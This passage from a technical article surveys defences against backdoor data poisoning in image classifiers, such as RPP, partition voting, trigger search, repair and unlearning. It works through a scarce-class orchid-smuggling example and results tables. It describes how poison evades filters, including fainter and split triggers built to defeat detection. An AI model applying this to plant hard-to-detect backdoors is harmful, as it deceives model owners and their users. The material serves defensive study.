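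An unusual clean photograph could fail the same test. Suppose only two of 1,000 test pictures show orchids. Adding a photograph of an orchid out of flower helps the model recognise one more orchid but makes it mistake three houseplants for orchids. The model gets two more pictures wrong overall, so RONI rejects the photograph, even though it may be the only example of its kind. Scoring each class separately would avoid this, but with two test orchids, the orchid score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

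### Why a planted feature looks like a natural one

All these filters rely on some difference between poisoned and clean examples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no such difference is guaranteed without further assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large standard dataset, and kept the correct labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model towards answering "cat". An honestly collected dataset could look similar if people happened to photograph cats in hats.

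Some datasets contain such triggers even though no attacker added them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to other ImageNet pictures could make a model answer "tennis ball". They also cite research showing that models trained on CIFAR-10 tend to call any animal with antlers a deer.

In the orchid case, no automatic filter can tell from the pictures and labels alone whether the sixty photographs came from the smuggler or an honest source. If they had come from an honest nursery that happens to use a blue cloth, the marketplace would have the same hundred pictures with the same labels. The filter must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot remove the smuggler's photographs and keep the nursery's. Every label here is correct, unlike in the earlier impossibility result for small groups, which relied on false labels.

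The marketplace may not need to know whether a smuggler or a nursery supplied the pictures, because a model that recognises the orchid by its cloth is unreliable either way. The marketplace needs photographs that show the plant and the cloth separately, and deleting sixty genuine pictures of a rare plant won't provide them.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a given feature when the training data contains k of them. They define the feature's strength as

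g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is how much one more example helps. They illustrated this by adding a small red square to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detector removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and they report that it works against a variety of standard attacks.

They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so there is no reason to flag the trigger first. This is a problem for a scarce class. Their example of a strong feature is the appearance of a rare dog breed, because each new picture of the breed quickly improves the model's accuracy on it. A petal shape that occurs in only forty pictures could be strong for the same reason, and the detector might remove the genuine orchid pictures.

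### Filters tested on uneven data

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 existing filters and one of its own on versions of CIFAR-10 in which nine of the ten classes were small and the tenth was up to 200 times their size. The table shows the percentage of poisoned pictures that three of the filters found. The BadNets attack gives its poisoned pictures false labels, while Narcissus keeps the correct ones.

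| Filter | Attack | Equal classes | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | BadNets | 97.8% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | BadNets | 93.1% | 55.6% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 0.1% |
| RPP | BadNets | 98.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Activation clustering | Narcissus | 9.3% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | Narcissus | 12.1% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
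| RPP | Narcissus | 96.1% | 95.6% | 83.7% | 67.4% | 56.7% |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures found almost none of the BadNets images when the classes were most imbalanced. They did badly against Narcissus even when the classes were balanced. The Narcissus result may matter more for self-poisoning, because both attacks use correct labels.

In randomized probability perturbation (RPP), the owner trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each picture several times and measures how much the model's probabilities change. A strong trigger still determines the model's answer when the picture is noisy, so the probabilities for a poisoned picture change little. The owner repeats the test on about 100 pictures known to be clean, and flags any training picture whose probabilities change less than those of nearly all the clean ones.

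With 100 clean pictures and the usual setting of 5%, the theory limits false alarms to

5% + 1/101 ≈ 6%

But at the highest imbalance, RPP wrongly flagged 14% of clean pictures in the BadNets test and 23% in the Narcissus test. The rate of false flags stayed within the limit on a separate group of clean pictures that the researchers had set aside. The difference may arise because the preliminary model has already trained on the pictures being inspected, which makes its answers on them more stable.

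If the Narcissus rates applied evenly to the orchid class, RPP would remove about 34 of the 60 poisoned pictures and 9 of the 40 clean ones. The poisoned share would fall from 60% to 46%, which is still high enough to be dangerous.

In most of the main tests, the attacker relabelled pictures from small classes as the large one. In one test closer to the orchid case, the attacker used BadNets to make the model output a small class. At the highest imbalance, RPP found 90% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. If the large class kept all 5,000 of its pictures, the small class had 25 clean pictures and about 16 poisoned ones, which made 39% of the class poisoned. This result is encouraging, although the poisoned pictures had false labels.

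RPP did worse against attackers who planned for it. When they used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the data, RPP found 99.7% of the poison with classes of equal size but only 46.5% at the highest imbalance.

### Voting between separately trained models

An owner who can't find the poison can try to limit how much of the model it affects. NSA recommends combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. Partition voting is a precise version of this, in which the owner divides the training examples among k groups by a fixed rule, trains one model on each group and has the models vote on every new input.

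Each poisoned example goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, and "houseplant" beats "orchid" by 180 votes to 40. An attacker who adds 69 examples can at most narrow the result to 111 against 109, so "houseplant" still wins. In general, an attacker who adds r examples cannot change the winner if it leads by more than 2r votes. This guarantee, the certificate, holds whatever the attacker puts in the examples.

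The difficulty is that each model trains on a small part of the data. With 250 groups and forty clean orchid photographs, at most forty models see a clean orchid. If the rule spreads the photographs at random, some groups get more than one, and the expected number of models that see any is

250 × (1 − (249/250)⁴⁰) ≈ 37

Even if all 37 models correctly classify an orchid on a bare table, the other 213 were trained on no orchids without the cloth, and most of them on no orchids at all. The orchid class can win only if the other votes are split among at least six classes. If most of those 213 models classify the orchid as the same houseplant, the orchid class loses.

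The certificate can even apply to this wrong answer, because it guarantees only that the poison didn't change the result. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which counts only answers that are correct and certified.

Partition voting does protect lawful houseplants photographed on blue cloth. The smuggler's sixty photographs are in the training data of about 53 of the 250 models, too few to outvote the others if those agree on the right plant. The defence can therefore stop someone from getting innocent listings blocked by adding blue cloth, but still miss smuggled orchids photographed without it.

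Using fewer groups helps the models learn the orchid but weakens the certificate. With ten groups, each model gets about four clean orchids and six poisoned ones. Even a unanimous vote is then protected against only four poisoned examples, far fewer than the smuggler's sixty.

Lin and colleagues measured this loss with 50 groups and nine false labels. Certified accuracy fell from 56.2% with equal-sized classes to 14.8% at the highest imbalance, where always guessing the same class would score 10%. If each small class had 25 pictures, at most half of the models could have been trained on any pictures from a given small class. Some of the drop probably came from the smaller training set, since shrinking nine classes removed most of the data.

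Khaddaj and colleagues note that this defence assumes each useful natural feature appears in more examples than the attacker can poison. They consider this unrealistic for real datasets, where many important features occur in only a few examples.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

After training, the owner can look for a backdoor in the model itself. For each class, Neural Cleanse gradually adjusts a pattern to find a small one that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the owner treats that class as suspicious.

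Every image model, even an unpoisoned one, has some patterns like this. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse sometimes produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane. This pattern naturally led the model to predict "airplane", although no attacker had planted it.

They improved the search by first making a repaired copy of the model, then looking for a pattern that causes errors in the original but not in the copy. A natural pattern such as the aeroplane should cause errors in both, so the search excludes it. This method detected poisoned models more reliably than Neural Cleanse at every amount of poison they tried.

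A search for small patterns may still miss a blue cloth that fills most of the picture. The smuggler's main plan doesn't use the cloth, so there is no trigger for the search to find.

### The trade-off between hiding and surviving

More poison usually makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured both effects. In the table, the detection score shows how well their search ranked poisoned models as more suspicious than clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The third row is a version of BadNets with correct labels.

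| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Attack success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| BadNets, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

With correct labels, the attacker needed far more pictures to reach a similar success rate, and the model was easier to detect. This helps an owner facing a self-poisoning attack with a plain trigger, but computed triggers are harder to find. One clean-label attack that used them on ImageNet succeeded 46% of the time and had a detection score of only 0.55.

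To remove backdoors, Lukas and Kerschbaum trained the poisoned model further on a small set of trusted pictures. Their method keeps the model's weights close to their old values but pushes its internal responses away from the old ones. They aimed to preserve what the model needs to handle the trusted pictures and disable everything else. They called a model repaired if the attack succeeded no more than 5% of the time, and they stopped if accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points.

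On CIFAR-10, they repaired every model poisoned with the six existing attacks they surveyed, using 500 trusted pictures, or 1% of the training data. On ImageNet, they needed 2.5%, about 31,000 pictures. Repair lowered accuracy more when more pictures were poisoned. Removing a BadNets backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model lowered accuracy by about 1 point with 10 poisoned pictures and by nearly 2 points with 2,000.

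They also designed a stronger attack that splits a trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece in each poisoned picture and later shows several pieces together. It still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, even when the repair used 5% of the data as trusted pictures. But their search easily detected the models poisoned this way. They found no data-poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair.

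It's unclear whether this applies to classes with few clean examples, because the researchers varied the number of poisoned pictures but kept the clean data fixed. They also didn't test whether some classes are easier to poison than others.

Repair could also damage the class it is meant to protect. A random 1% of a million-picture dataset would probably contain at most one orchid photograph. A method that disables the parts of the model not needed to classify the trusted pictures could therefore erase the model's ability to recognise the orchid. The 2-point limit wouldn't prevent this, because orchids make up far less than 2% of the test pictures. The trusted set needs enough pictures of every class that matters, and the owner needs to check accuracy on each class separately.

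### Testing on pictures the attacker had no part in

A few trusted photographs can do more good as a test than as training data. If the model misses 30% of orchids on ordinary backgrounds, the chance that it recognises ten independent ones in a row is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

If a model recognises all n test orchids, the owner can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model classifies all ten test pictures correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is still 26%. For thirty pictures, it is about 10%. Ten pictures are therefore enough to reveal a serious failure, but not to prove that the model is good. The pictures have to be independent, so ten photographs of one plant on one table don't count as ten.

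The marketplace should also test the model on photographs of lawful plants on the cloths and tables that appear in its orchid listings. If the model calls a houseplant on blue cloth an orchid, it has learned to recognise the cloth instead of the plant. The marketplace has to think of the right background to try, but with a hundred training pictures it can list the common ones by hand. For traffic lights, a car company could cover everything except the light in its test pictures and see whether the classifier still gets the colour right.

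The NSA recommends repeating these checks whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. It also says that slow changes more likely come from drift and abrupt ones from an attacker. Self-poisoning can break this rule because it can be gradual. The attackers who moved an intrusion detector's boundary did so in small steps, and the update-direction checks for face recognition treat steady movement towards one point as a warning sign.

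### Going back to an earlier model

If a test shows that the new model has learned the cloth, the owner can return to the previous version. This is quick if the owner has kept the old model and its training data. It also discards everything else the new model learned, and for the orchid it restores a model trained on only forty photographs. If the poison arrived over several rounds of training, the previous version may contain some of it too.

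The owner can instead delete the poison and train a new model from scratch. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that this fails if the owner has found only some of the poison, because the remaining examples can teach the new model the same trigger. If the marketplace finds fifty of the smuggler's sixty photographs, ten remain alongside the forty clean ones, so 20% of the training data is still poisoned. A good record of sources helps most here, since it can lead the owner to poisoned photographs that look harmless.

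Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining from scratch. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) cites a paper titled *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. *Delta-Influence* (2024) credits Pawelczyk and colleagues with pointing out the difficulties that arise when the owner hasn't identified all of the manipulated data.

Unlearning gives mixed results even when the owner knows which data is poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 models under this assumption and found that success varied widely with the type of attack and its setting. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of false labels to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

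Schoepf and Foster designed an unlearning method for owners who have found only part of the poison. It reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method, but an average over all classes could hide a large loss on the orchid. Unlearning also doesn't add clean examples, so a model that forgets the sixty photographs still has only forty from which to learn the plant.

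### The defences compared

The table is for a class like the orchid, with few clean examples and more poisoned ones. Its RPP figures come from the tests at the highest imbalance.

| Defence | Assumption | Behaviour on a scarce class | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of sources | The records are accurate | Help to trace poison, but don't show that an honest-looking example is misleading | Storage and administration |
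| Agreement between websites | Many independent sites cover the subject | Rejects much of the genuine data | Lost examples |
| Limits per source | Attackers can't easily open new accounts | Help if verified sources are exempt | Fewer examples |
| Waiting period | Poison becomes easier to recognise with time | Prolongs the shortage | An out-of-date model |
| Outlier removal, activation clustering, spectral signatures | Poison is a minority and looks different | Can remove clean examples first once poison exceeds half the class | Lost examples; the last two also need a training run |
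| RONI | Each poisoned example lowers accuracy | Keeps useful-looking poison and may reject unusual clean examples | About one training run per example |
| RPP | Noise changes predictions less on poisoned pictures | Found 57% of Narcissus poison and 83% of BadNets poison | A training run, about 100 clean pictures and false alarms of 14–23% |
| Partition voting | Useful features appear in more examples than the attacker can add | The class rarely wins a vote | Many models and lower accuracy |
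| Trigger search | A small added pattern causes the failure | May miss large features and cannot find a failure caused by a missing one | A separate search for each class |
| Repair with trusted data | The trusted set covers every class | May erase the class if the set leaves it out | 1–2.5% of the data and up to 2 points of accuracy |
| Independent tests | The attacker didn't influence the test pictures | Ten to thirty varied pictures can reveal a serious failure | Collecting the pictures |
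| Rollback | The earlier version is clean | Restores a model that barely knew the class | Lost updates |
| Unlearning | The owner has found most of the poison | Leaves too few clean examples to learn from | Some accuracy, with uncertain results |
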